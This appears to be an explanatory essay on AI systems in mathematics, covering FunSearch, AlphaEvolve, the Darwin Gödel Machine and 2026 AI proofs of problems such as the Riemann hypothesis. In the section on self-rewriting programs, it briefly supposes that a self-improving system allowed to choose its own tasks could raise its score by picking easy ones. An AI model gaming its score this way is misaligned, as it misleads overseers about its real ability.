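1. People write an evaluator, which scores any answer, and a skeleton, which is a program with one function left open. They fill the gap with a trivial function to begin with.
2. FunSearch picks two versions of that function from its database, favouring short and high-scoring ones. It shows them to a language model, the worse one first.
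3. The model continues the series by writing a third version.
4. The evaluator runs the new version. FunSearch discards it if it crashes, takes too long or gives an invalid answer, and otherwise stores it with its score.
5. The cycle starts again, and repeats about a million times.

FunSearch keeps several separate populations of programs so that the programs don't all become variations on one idea. It periodically deletes the worse half of the populations and restarts each deleted population with a good program from a surviving one.

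The language model's parameters never change, so all the progress is in the stored programs. Romera-Paredes and colleagues think the model used little knowledge of the problem and mainly supplied "diverse (syntactically correct) programs with occasionally interesting ideas".

AlphaEvolve runs the same loop on a larger scale. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) report in *AlphaEvolve* that FunSearch changes one function of up to 20 lines, while AlphaEvolve edits whole files of hundreds of lines. AlphaEvolve also uses stronger language models and needs thousands of attempts instead of millions. People still define the task and write the evaluator.

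### How programs differ from tours

There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible tours of twenty cities, but infinitely many possible programs, because you can always add another line to a program. Johnson's example of the whole numbers showed that an infinite space isn't enough to make a search creative, but programs have two other useful properties.

A short program can describe a huge object. One of FunSearch's results is a collection of 237,984 lists of 24 digits each, about 5.7 million digits in total, and a program of only a few lines generates it. Most collections of that size have no short description, so a search through short programs will never find them. Romera-Paredes and colleagues suggest that this restriction helps, because the answers mathematicians want usually have a lot of structure.

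A program can also work on inputs that nobody has supplied yet, whereas a tour applies only to the cities it was built for. But no general method can determine whether a program will ever finish, so the evaluator has to impose a time limit.

### Cap sets

The cap set problem is to find the largest number of points one can choose with no three on a line. Each point is a list of n digits, all 0, 1 or 2. Three different points form a line if their digits add up to a multiple of 3 in every position. In two dimensions the points make a 3 × 3 grid with 12 lines, some of which wrap around the edges, such as the line through (0,1), (1,2) and (2,0).

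The points (0,0), (0,1), (1,0) and (1,1) contain no line. Three digits that are each 0 or 1 add up to a multiple of 3 only if they are all equal, so three of these points could form a line only if they were the same point.

Five points always contain a line. If no row of the grid holds three of them, the rows must hold two, two and one, so one point, P, is alone in its row. The three other lines through P cover the other two rows. The remaining four points lie on these three lines, so two of them must share a line with P. The largest cap set in two dimensions therefore has four points.

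The four-dimensional version is the card game SET. Its 81 cards are the points, and OEIS's *Maximum numbers of cards that would have no SET* gives 20 as the most cards that can contain no set. Nobody knows the exact maximum beyond six dimensions. FunSearch matched the best known results in dimensions three to seven and beat the one in dimension eight:

| Dimension | Points in the space | Largest cap set known before | FunSearch |
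|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 9 |
| 4 | 81 | 20 | 20 |
| 5 | 243 | 45 | 45 |
| 6 | 729 | 112 | 112 |
| 7 | 2,187 | 236 | 236 |
| 8 | 6,561 | 496 | 512 |

In eight dimensions there are 2⁶⁵⁶¹ sets of points, or about 10¹⁹⁷⁵, and about seven million lines to avoid. FunSearch had a language model write a function that gives each point a priority, rather than searching the sets directly. Its skeleton goes through the points from the highest priority to the lowest and adds each one unless it would complete a line. This always produces a cap set (Fawzi 2026, *FunSearch*), so the evaluator only has to count its points.

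The starting function gives every point the same priority. If the skeleton takes the points in dictionary order, it selects the 2⁸ = 256 lists made of 0s and 1s. People can do better by combining smaller cap sets. Attaching every point of one cap set to every point of another gives a cap set whose dimension is the sum of theirs, so the 236 points in dimension seven and the two in dimension one make 472 in dimension eight. Mathematicians had reached 496 with a more complicated combination. FunSearch found 512 without being given a method for combining cap sets.

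The winning function is a strange list of conditions and multipliers such as 0.5 and 1.5. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed that it often checks whether a digit equals the one in the same position counted from the other end. They named these matches "reflections" and used them to rewrite the set by hand as four groups of 128 points. One group consists of the points with no zeros and at least two of three possible reflections. Half of the 256 points without zeros meet this condition.

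In a related problem, researchers improved the search by reading a program that FunSearch had found. The size of the largest cap set in n dimensions grows roughly like Cⁿ, and mathematicians had proved that C is at least 2.2180. FunSearch raised this lower bound to 2.2184. The researchers then saw that its program divided the digits into four groups of three, and that rotating the three digits within any one group left the set unchanged. They restricted FunSearch to sets with this kind of symmetry. The smaller search space allowed it to handle larger problems, and the lower bound rose to 2.2202. The best upper bound is still about 2.756.

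The record of 512 points still stood in November 2026, when Holden found cap sets in dimensions 9 and 11 that were larger than any previously known in those dimensions (*Large caps in F₃⁹ and F₃¹¹*, 2026). The new cap set in dimension 9 has 1,104 points, up from 1,082, and consists of three layers of 512, 80 and 512 points. Both outer layers are FunSearch's cap set in different coordinates.

Holden obtained it with a rule called the reflection lift. The rule starts with a cap set of s points that stays the same when two of its coordinates change sign (which swaps 1 and 2). It replaces those two coordinates with four and produces a cap set of 4(s + c) points, where c is the number of original points with zeros in both coordinates. A classical cap set in dimension six has s = 112 and c = 16, which gives 512 points. The classical one in dimension seven has s = 236 and c = 40, which gives 1,104.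 FunSearch's discovery is therefore a lifted version of a set that Hill described in 1973. Holden used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to help with the exploration, the code and the manuscript.

### Multiplying matrices

A matrix is a table of numbers, and multiplying two 4 × 4 matrices in the usual way takes 64 multiplications. Well-chosen additions can replace some of them. For example, the product of the complex numbers a + bi and c + di is (ac − bd) + (ad + bc)i. Computing this directly takes four multiplications, but three are enough because ad + bc equals (a + b)(c + d) − ac − bd.

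In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply 2 × 2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. A 4 × 4 matrix is a 2 × 2 arrangement of 2 × 2 blocks, so using his method at both levels takes 7 × 7 = 49 multiplications. AlphaEvolve found a method that takes 48 for matrices of complex numbers.

It did this by evolving a program that searches for such methods. The starting program gradually adjusted a table of coefficients to reduce the error, much as training adjusts a neural network. Over 15 rounds of changes, AlphaEvolve added random noise, a penalty for coefficients far from whole numbers or half-integers, and other features. The evaluator then rounded the coefficients, because the method has to be exact to be useful.

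The saving is small, but it grows with the size of the matrices. Splitting matrices of 4,096 rows and columns down to single numbers takes six rounds, which requires 48⁶ multiplications instead of 49⁶, or about 12% fewer.

The post *About That 4x4 Matrix Multiplication Result* criticises the way DeepMind presented this, since a formula from 1968 by Shmuel Winograd also needs only 48 multiplications. It relies on the identity

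x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ = (x₁ + y₂)(x₂ + y₁) − x₁x₂ − y₁y₂.

The term x₁x₂ depends only on a row of the first matrix, so it needs calculating only once for all four columns of the second. However, the identity assumes that x₂y₂ equals y₂x₂, which is true of numbers but not of matrices. Winograd's formula therefore can't be applied to blocks as AlphaEvolve's can.

Later in 2025, *A non-commutative algorithm for multiplying 4x4 matrices using 48 non-complex multiplications* removed the need for complex coefficients. Epoch AI's *The Rank of the 4×4 Matrix-Multiplication Tensor* lists finding a method with 47 multiplications as an unsolved problem. An earlier DeepMind system found one only for arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0. Epoch AI warns that more computing power might solve the problem without any mathematical insight.

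Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 other mathematical problems. It matched the best known result on about 75% and beat it on about 20%. But a good result doesn't always come with an explanation. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes a problem in which the evaluator tested AlphaEvolve's programs only on perfect squares. AlphaEvolve solved it for every perfect square, but sometimes it found a construction that worked without identifying the principle behind it.

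### New methods for old cities

The same approach works for the travelling salesman problem if the candidates are methods for finding tours. In 2024 Fei Liu and colleagues used a language model to evolve part of an established method called guided local search. Local search starts with any tour and repeatedly replaces two of its legs with two others that make the tour shorter. For example, if four cities are at the corners of a square with sides one unit long, a tour that uses both diagonals has length 2 + 2√2, or about 4.83. Replacing the diagonals with the two unused sides reduces the length to 4.

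With more cities, the search can get stuck on a tour that no such swap improves, even though a better one exists. Guided local search then temporarily lengthens some legs, which makes other swaps look worthwhile. People had written several rules for choosing these legs, and Liu's system evolved new ones in two days.

On problems with 20 and 50 cities, the best evolved rule led to tours with a gap of 0% from the optimum. With 100 cities, the tours were 0.032% too long on average. The best hand-written rules did worse in the same number of steps, but standard exact solvers do better at this size. Concorde, which builds on the method of Dantzig, Fulkerson and Johnson, usually takes only seconds to find the shortest tour of 100 cities and prove that it is the shortest.

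The cities stayed fixed, and the final score used their true distances. The search produced a new rule rather than an arrangement of cities, and the rule also works for cities that were not in the problems used to evolve it. But people decided to search for rules instead of tours.

FunSearch made a bigger improvement on a related problem, packing items that arrive one at a time into as few bins as possible. A common rule, best fit, puts each item in the fullest bin that has room for it. On problems with 100,000 items, best fit used 3.79% more bins than a theoretical minimum, and FunSearch's rule used 0.03% more. In another test, the advantage of a rule that FunSearch evolved on small problems grew on larger ones.

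Suppose an item of size 25 arrives and two bins have 40 and 60 units of space left. Best fit chooses the first bin, leaving a gap of 15, which may be too small for any later item. One of FunSearch's rules gives the first bin a score of −40,625 and the second −1,100, so it chooses the second. If the first bin had only 30 units left, its score would be 20,625 and the rule would choose it. The rule uses the fullest bin only if the item nearly fills it. This is a general idea about packing, but it was the researchers who put it into words.

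In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems on 16 tasks. The most common edit was adjusting a number in an existing program. Changes to a program's overall structure were rarer but more likely to raise the score. About 30% of the lines the systems added were exact copies of lines they had deleted. A record score therefore doesn't show that a system has found a new method, and someone has to read the program to check.

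### Gangloff's argument about candidate types

Silvère Gangloff (2026), in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*, accepts that these systems make real discoveries but argues that they are all of one sort. The argument, which builds on Tom Zahavy's work on abduction, runs roughly as follows:

1. A search can't score candidates until something has settled what type of thing a candidate is.
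2. In FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, the problem statement settles this. It asks for a set, a sequence or some other construction that already has a name.
3. More computing power, better scoring and better prompts all help to search that type more thoroughly, but they don't create another one.
4. Some of the most important concepts in mathematics were new types of object.
5. Therefore systems of this kind can't reach such concepts, however long they run.

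Gangloff's main example is the Turing machine. In 1936 a "computer" was a person who calculated by following fixed rules. Turing described this activity precisely enough to make it a mathematical object, and could then prove things about what it can and can't do. He first had to see that mathematics could study this activity at all, and he had no list of possible definitions of computation to score. Similarly, George Boole made reasoning into an object of algebra, and Kurt Gödel turned proofs into objects within arithmetic.

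Another example is group theory. By 1824 Niels Abel had shown that no general formula solves fifth-degree equations using only arithmetic and roots. Some of these equations can still be solved this way, and no number of examples could explain why others can't. Évariste Galois explained this by associating each equation with a group, a collection of ways to rearrange its solutions. By contrast, FunSearch's cap set is what Gangloff calls a witness, a single example that settles whether something exists.

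Gangloff considers the reply that a machine could propose many definitions and score each by how many theorems follow from it. This might well work for judging definitions, and Gangloff says it resembles what evolutionary systems already do. But the machine would still need a way to choose what to define. Language models have been trained on far more text about how people calculate than Turing had read. In Gangloff's view, they still have no reason to single out calculation from the rest of their training data as something worth defining.

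The claim in step 5 is about what these systems can reach at all, not how long they would take. It assumes that language models only recombine moves they have learned. Gangloff infers this mainly because nearly all the headline results of self-directed AI mathematics are witnesses, and admits it is a conjecture.

Step 3 is the weakest part, because a type can be as broad as we like. Lenat's AM searched for mathematical concepts, so "concept" was its candidate type, and prime numbers were a new kind of object for it. A language model's candidates are texts, and Turing's paper is a text, so it is hard to see how a fixed type could make the Turing machine impossible to find in principle. As with Fodor's argument about children, a limit on what a system can express is different from a limit on what it is likely to find. Gangloff is more convincing about the second limit, because hardly any short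 texts contain a good new definition, and nobody knows how to score one before people have used it.

Turing's problem also helped him more than the example suggests. David Hilbert had asked for a definite method for deciding whether any given mathematical statement is provable. Proving that no such method exists requires defining "method" first. Alonzo Church and Emil Post published their own definitions in the same year, so the question itself seems to have led people to this new type of object. It would have led a machine trying to answer it in the same direction.

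### A test for real concepts

Gangloff proposes a way to tell a concept from a witness. A witness is usually long and specific to its problem, while a concept is usually short and leads to results that nobody could prove before. An explicit definition never makes anything newly provable in principle, so this has to mean provable in practice. The test works only in hindsight, because people need time to find a concept's uses.

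The 48-multiplication method is a witness by this standard, because it is a long table of coefficients that people use only to multiply matrices. FunSearch's cap set is a less obvious case. It appears twice inside Holden's larger cap set, but Holden built the larger set from classical cap sets and recognised the pieces afterwards. The reflection lift is a better candidate for a concept. It is short, it explains where the 512 points come from, and it gave a new record in another dimension. But it comes from a mathematician working with an AI model, and it is too recent to know how widely it will be used. FunSearch's packing rule is short and works on new problems, but it is still a rule for choosing a bin, which is what the researchers asked for.

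Shortness and reuse therefore don't guarantee a new type. Dharna and colleagues make a good case that reward-driven search creates new knowledge, but an unusually large bet in poker is still a bet, so their examples don't refute Gangloff either.

Gangloff calls the claim "an empirical bet, not a first principle". One clear counterexample would refute it, namely a system that proposes a new category of object whose consequences later show its value. Gangloff knew of none in August 2026, before that autumn's AI proofs of famous problems.

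### Programs that rewrite themselves

A system that can change its own search procedure looks like a natural place to find a counterexample. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Gödel machine* is a theoretical design for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change would be an improvement. Such proofs are nearly always impossible in practice, so the system in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tests its changes instead.

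It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to read, write and run code. The agent studies its own failures on a set of programming tasks, suggests a new feature and adds it to its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it goes into an archive with its score. The system then picks another agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. Weak agents can always be picked, because they may lead to better ones.

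After 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a test of fixing problems in real software, had risen from 20% to 50%. Its score on a test in several programming languages rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The system did worse when the original agent made all the changes, so the agents had become better at improving agents. Eurisko, by contrast, had only introduced bugs when it tried to rewrite its own control program.

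The improvements included better editing tools, ways of handling long inputs, and a review step where the system checks proposed solutions. Some were reusable, since they also helped when Zhang and colleagues switched to other language models and tasks. But programmers already knew all of them. The language model, the archive and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed, and every candidate was a coding agent judged by the same tests.

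Other systems change their tools in different ways. EvoX, one of the four systems that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, revises its search strategy during a run. AlphaEvolve sped up the training of the language model that it runs on. Cognizant (2026) reported in August that a self-improving agent had broken a circle-packing record from 2011 by about 0.023%. The agent replaced two matching circles on either side of a diagonal with one larger circle on the diagonal. The improved tool found a better arrangement, but people had specified that the answer should be an arrangement of circles.

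So far, self-modifying systems have changed their own tools but haven't produced a new type of object. A tool can also be a new type of object, as the Turing machine was when it was used to answer Hilbert's question. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes Python, which can express any computation, so it could in principle produce a new type of object while trying to improve itself. But its score measures only how well it programs, so a new mathematical idea that didn't improve its programming wouldn't raise the score. Letting the system choose its own tasks would remove this restriction, but it could then raise its score by choosing easy ones.

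## AI proofs of famous mathematical problems in 2026

Gangloff's challenge, to find an AI system that proposes a valuable new category of object, dates from August 2026. By the end of November, AI had settled several problems that many mathematicians expected to need new concepts. Finding a proof resembles playing Go in that the rules never change. Every step has to follow from accepted axioms by accepted logic, so every provable theorem is in the search space from the start. But a proof can introduce new ideas on the way, and it is worth asking whether four results of 2026 did. (AI also solved the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow that year.)

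### Unit distances

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine points spaced one unit apart in a row give eight such pairs, and a three-by-three grid gives 12. Two circles of radius one cross in at most two places, so any two points share at most two neighbours at distance one. If every point has d such neighbours, it follows that d is at most about √(2n).

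Erdős's best arrangement was a fine square grid. If one unit is √5 times the grid's spacing, each point away from the edge has eight neighbours, because 5 = 1² + 2². If it is √65 times the spacing, each has 16, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². With √1105, each has 32. Since 65 = 5 × 13 and 1,105 = 5 × 13 × 17, each further prime that is one more than a multiple of 4 doubles the number of neighbours. But the grid must also grow. Including 13 takes about 13 times as many points, and including 17 takes 17 times as many again. Because each doubling multiplies the number of points by a larger factor than the last, the number of neighbours grows more slowly than any fixed power of n, even n to the power 0.001. Erdős conjectured that the same limit applies to every arrangement.

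In May 2026 an OpenAI model found arrangements in which every doubling costs the same. Nine mathematicians, most of them number theorists or combinatorialists, checked the proof and rewrote it in a shorter form. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, explain the construction, which works roughly as follows:

1. Treat the grid points as complex numbers a + bi. In this system 5 splits into (2 + i)(2 − i), and dividing one factor by the other gives (3 + 4i)/5, which has length one. Adding this number to a point therefore moves it exactly one unit.
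2. Move to a larger number field, a system of numbers closed under ordinary arithmetic that also contains roots such as √5 and √13. Suppose each number in the field has f complex coordinates. A single prime such as 101 can then split into f pairs of factors, and each pair offers a separate choice. The number of unit steps grows exponentially with f, without any need for larger primes.
3. Take all the numbers of a suitable kind that lie in a bounded region of this f-dimensional space.
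4. Keep one coordinate of each number, which gives a set of points in the plane. The model chose fields in which a number that has length one in one coordinate has length one in all of them, so a unit step hardly ever leaves the region.
5. Let f grow without limit.

For illustration, suppose that raising f by one multiplies the number of points by a million and doubles each point's neighbours. Each point then has about n to the power 0.05 neighbours, however large n becomes. In the version that Alon and colleagues work out in full, the power is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which still contradicts the conjecture because the conjecture required the power to shrink to zero as n grows. Will Sawin, one of the co-authors, has since improved on the model's arrangement.

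Most of the parts were old. Golod and Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite sequences of fields that don't become too sparse as f grows, and others had used such fields to design codes and pack spheres. Mathematicians had also counted numbers of length one in a fixed field. Alon and colleagues identify letting f grow as a new ingredient. The edited record of the model's reasoning includes the suggestion that numbers of enormous degree might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples".

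The experts praised the result but differed about how original it was. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet* quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers saying that no earlier AI proof had come close to the standard of a top journal. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, said that the model had not invented anything fundamentally new but had "executed like an amazing mathematician". In Physics World's *AI-led solutions of Erdős problems spark debate over the future of mathematics* (2026), Arul Shankar, another of the nine, credited AI models with "original ingenious ideas".

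These opinions are compatible, because using old tools in an unexpected place can be original. Melanie Matchett Wood plausibly suggests that nobody had done it because most experts believed Erdős and tried to prove the conjecture. She thinks the people who checked the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent the same time looking for one. The result is a witness by Gangloff's criterion, since it settles whether something exists. A proof that Erdős was right would probably have taught mathematicians more.

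### Zeros of the zeta function

The other three results concern the Riemann zeta function, which adds up 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ and so on. Mathematicians can extend it to complex values of s for which the sum does not converge. Leonhard Euler discovered that the function is also a product with one factor for each prime number, so it contains information about all the primes. Much of that information is in its zeros, the values of s at which it equals zero. Apart from the zeros at the negative even numbers, every zero has a real part between 0 and 1. The Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, is that this real part is always ½, which would put all these zeros on one vertical line.

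Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6% of the nontrivial zeros of the Riemann zeta function lie on the critical line. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that an unreleased version of Claude had raised this lower bound to 67.2%.

Claude found the new bound, which nobody had asked for, while trying and failing to settle the Riemann hypothesis itself. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, had told it to "take a real stab" at the hypothesis. Claude tried 650 ideas, none of which worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half directing about 60 copies of itself, which ran thousands of numerical checks and reviewed one another's arguments. Sumner added little beyond messages such as "keep going".

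The proof combines a method Bombieri published in 2000 with recent work extending a 1973 technique of Montgomery's. Claude set up a single algebraic object in which zeros on the line account for positive parts and zeros off the line for negative ones. It then applied an inequality that needs only two overall measurements. The simplest inequality of this kind is that if some numbers have a positive sum T and their squares add up to S, at least T²/S of the numbers are positive. For example, if the numbers add up to 10 and their squares to 20, at least five are positive, because the squares of four numbers that add up to 10 or more must add up to at least 25. According to Anthropic, the new step was in some sense to treat the positive and negative parts together.

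Outside experts rated the originality of this result higher than OpenAI had rated its own result in May. According to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem*, James Maynard of Oxford said the problem had needed "a new real idea", which the result seemed to provide. But he saw no way that such methods could lead to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself. Even a proof that 100% of the zeros are on the critical line would allow exceptions, as long as they made up a vanishing share of the infinite total.

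This is a counterexample to part of the fixed-ingredients objection. People asked the model to prove or disprove the Riemann hypothesis, and it chose a different question that it could make progress on. A route planner can't switch questions like this. But mathematicians had already been working on the new question for decades, so the model didn't invent the objective it chose.

### The quasi-Riemann hypothesis

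A zero of the Riemann zeta function with real part β makes the number of primes up to x differ from the expected number by an amount that grows roughly like xᵝ. There are about 4 × 10⁹⁷ primes below 10¹⁰⁰. If every β is ½, the error is around 10⁵⁰, ignoring factors that grow more slowly, so about the first half of the digits are right. If β could be arbitrarily close to 1, nobody could guarantee that any fixed share of the digits was right.

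The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is the weaker claim that β never exceeds some limit below 1. *A conditional bound Λ ≤ 0.13963 for the de Bruijn–Newman constant* (2026) gives the exact statement that OpenAI released on 6 October, which is that neither the zeta function nor any Dirichlet L-function has a zero with a real part above 7/8. Dirichlet L-functions are related to the zeta function and carry information about particular kinds of primes, such as those ending in 7. With this limit, the error in the estimated number of primes below 10¹⁰⁰ is around 3 × 10⁸⁷, so roughly the first ten digits of the estimate are right.

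Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the proof's implications "staggering", because most known consequences of the Riemann hypothesis also follow from the weaker version. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that the proof revealed hidden connections between old concepts and introduced no new ones. Mathematicians had long expected even the weaker version to need new concepts. Alexander Dunn of Georgia Tech called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Dunn and Radziwiłł are well placed to judge, since the proof relies partly on techniques they pioneered.

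Experts understood this proof within two weeks, and other people soon built on it:

- *Improved zero-free half-planes for the quasi-Riemann hypothesis* (2026) keeps the original formulas, adjusts other parts of the argument and pushes the limit below 7/8.
- The paper on the de Bruijn–Newman constant concerns a number that is zero exactly when the Riemann hypothesis is true. Mathematicians knew that it was at most 0.2, and the new theorem, together with some further work, reduced this to about 0.14.
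- *Proof of the Quasi Riemann Hypothesis using Q[i]* (2026) gives another proof based on the numbers a + bi. Its author had the idea, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol wrote the first version, and the author then improved it.

The theorem rules out "Siegel zeros", hypothetical zeros very close to 1 that had obstructed number theorists for about a century. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, the mathematician Terence Tao (2026) invited people to explore the arguments against such zeros through an older question, the tenth discriminant problem. He presented the exercise as a way to use AI to deepen human understanding instead of replacing it.

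The quasi-Riemann proof is therefore good evidence that combining known ideas can solve a problem that seemed to require new ones. These follow-up papers also show that a new connection between old ideas can be reused.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis, which makes the same claim about Dirichlet L-functions. He published it only in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, because written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages. The code has about 17 million lines in 175,187 files.

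The organisations that maintain Lean confirmed the next day that the code proves the hypothesis. Rubinstein, in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes separate checks at the University of Waterloo. Every file compiled, the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a checker written independently of Lean's own accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and results the theorems rely on.

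The proof is based on one for a simpler version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials replace whole numbers. In the late 1960s Sergei Stepanov found an elementary way to prove cases of that version. To show that an equation has few solutions, he built a polynomial with a repeated zero at each solution. A polynomial of degree 1,000 has at most 1,000 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every solution, there can be at most 100 solutions. A repeated zero of a polynomial is also a zero of its derivative. For example, (x − 3)² and its derivative, 2(x − 3), are both zero at 3. Whole numbers have no obvious derivative, so the idea of a repeated zero is hard to carry over to the original hypothesis.

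Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of how they did it. Alpöge had set out to combine two very different ideas that worked in a simplified setting, one of them new, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. This led them to theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift could stand in for one unit of multiplicity. Claude then suggested using a chain of √X lifts to study a sum over the primes up to X, which means 1,000 lifts for the primes up to a million. Alpöge says this was one of tens of contributions that astonished him, and that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end.

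Alpöge's timeline begins with one of the results OpenAI released on 6 October, which used a method like Stepanov's, and ends on 16 November. So OpenAI's AI supplied a starting point, Alpöge saw where it might lead, and Claude did much of the rest. Alpöge works for Anthropic and has some interest in making Claude look good, but crediting Claude also leaves less credit for him. He has said he has little mastery of the area of mathematics in which Claude did most of that work.

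By early December, mathematicians understood the proof only in outline. On the day of the announcement, Tao (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well people had digested them, and put this one last, in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. His first impression was that the proof used the full power of two large modern areas, the Langlands program and arithmetic geometry. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said that the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

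Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic then used Claude to rewrite the proof, and on 25 November they posted a version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a per cent of the original length. Rubinstein wrote a 265-page guide with the help of several AI models. It derives the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 statements in classical terms, but doesn't fully prove any of the 13. The Lean code has no such gaps, but there is still no explanation that people can follow from beginning to end. Interest in one is high. Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December for a talk by Jack Thorne, a number theorist.

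### What forecasters expected

Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares two forecasts that Tao made about the Riemann hypothesis in 2026 with the outcome. In March, Tao said that such a problem would probably need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between previously unconnected areas. In October, he said that it was still beyond the reach of current AI, and that people and AI together might make further progress around 2050. Alpöge announced the proof five weeks later.

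The October forecast was wrong about what AI could do and how soon. The March forecast may turn out to be right, because it allowed for a new connection as well as a new type of mathematics, and early descriptions suggest the proof is more like a connection. Tao's caution was not unusual. Mowshowitz reports that the forecasting site Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and at around 2035 just before the announcement.

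François Charton, an AI engineer at a mathematics start-up, told Physics World in May that building theories was "completely out of reach right now" for AI and would probably remain so for some time. The Riemann proof doesn't clearly refute this, because a proof can draw on many theories without adding a new one.

### A map of five proofs

The neuroscientist Tony Zador tried to measure how widely the new proofs range. With Claude's help, he grouped about 30,000 highly cited papers into 35 fields of mathematics. He then assigned each file in five Lean proofs to a field, based on the names of the file and the results in it. AI produced two of the proofs, those of the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result. People had found the other three: Fermat's Last Theorem, Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, and the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture.

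Zador used two measures. The first is the effective number of fields, which is 1 if all the steps lie in one field and N if they are spread evenly over N fields. The second is the percentage of links, where one step uses another, that join steps in different fields. The Riemann proof scored highest on both, with an effective number of 12 fields and 29% of links joining different fields.

Zador warns that he is not a mathematician and that the analysis was automatic. He also had to sort Fermat's Last Theorem and Navier–Stokes more roughly than the others. Five proofs are too few to compare people with AI, and they are about different subjects. A Lean proof also has to include any background theory missing from Lean's standard library, so some of the variety may come from that theory rather than the argument itself. The map is evidence that this proof draws on many fields, but it can't show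 that AI proofs generally draw on more fields than human ones, or that people couldn't have made the same connections.

### Did these problems need new concepts?

One explanation of the year's results is that recombining known techniques can achieve much more than people thought. Suppose mathematics contains 10,000 well-known techniques and a very learned mathematician knows 300. There are about 50 million pairs of techniques, but the mathematician knows both techniques in only 44,850 of them, or about one in 1,100. For combinations of three, the share falls to about one in 37,000. The real difference is smaller, because people work together and look things up. Even so, a system that has read papers from every field can try combinations that no individual would think of.

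Another explanation is that the problems never needed new concepts, and mathematicians had misjudged them. Wood's remarks about the unit distance conjecture support this. So does another Erdős problem, which GPT-5.4 Pro solved earlier in 2026 after Liam Price, an amateur, gave it the statement. Physics World reports that for 60 years people had followed Erdős in approaching the problem through probability, while the model took another route and solved it in less than a page.

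One could object that this is a selection effect, in which AI solves the problems that happen not to need new ideas, these make the news, and the rest stay unsolved. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto said in May that AI had been lucky to find a case where experts had missed something, but he suspected such cases were not that rare. The Riemann hypothesis weakens the objection because people had named it in advance, more often than any other problem, as a test of whether AI had become really powerful.

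The meaning of "needing a new concept" is also unclear. Any defined term can be replaced by its definition, so no theorem strictly requires a new one. When mathematicians said that a problem needed new concepts, they presumably meant that without them no proof would be short enough for people to find. Length limits a machine that can write 17 million lines much less, so the mathematicians' claim may hold for people but not for AI. The shortened proof is some evidence against this, because at 40 lines to a page it would fill 1,900 pages, compared with 425,000 for the original. That is very long, but a team of specialists could read it.

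These two explanations can both be true. If recombining the existing ingredients was enough, it is surprising that nobody could tell this from the problems themselves.

### Search and judgement

Zador compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 by searching much further ahead than any person can. Every theorem already follows from the axioms, so he sees a proof as a path through a vast tree of possible arguments.

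In 2022 Gowers started a project to understand how people can find proofs at all, given that no general method can determine whether a statement has one. There are 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible strings of 1,000 symbols drawn from a set of 100, and most interesting proofs are far longer. Gowers argues that mathematicians do fairly little searching because they usually have a reason for each step. He set out to write programs that find proofs the same way.

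The same arithmetic rules out brute force for AI. Claude's 650 failed ideas and many later attempts were a tiny sample of what it might have tried, so it must have had good judgement about which arguments were promising. This makes AlphaGo, whose policy network directed its search to a few moves out of about 250, a better comparison than Deep Blue. Claude made these judgements itself in the work on zeta zeros, since Sumner gave it no mathematical advice. In the Riemann proof, Alpöge supplied some of the judgement by choosing the simplified setting and recognising what it corresponded to in the real problem.

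But AI seems to use this judgement differently from people. Jacob Tsimerman, who helped check the unit distance proof, told Scientific American that AI systems can work for longer "and in more treacherous waters" without getting overwhelmed. A mathematician who faces months of difficult work with little sign of success has good reason to stop. A failed attempt by a model takes a few hours of computing, so it is worth trying ideas that a sensible person would reject, even if the model is no better at judging them.

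Gowers also doubts rules that would always reserve credit for humans, but he worries that AI will erode expertise and mathematical culture, according to *From Solvers to Research* (2026). Mathematicians develop judgement largely by struggling with problems, and someone who had never done so might not have seen where the October result could lead.

### Concepts that nobody has read yet

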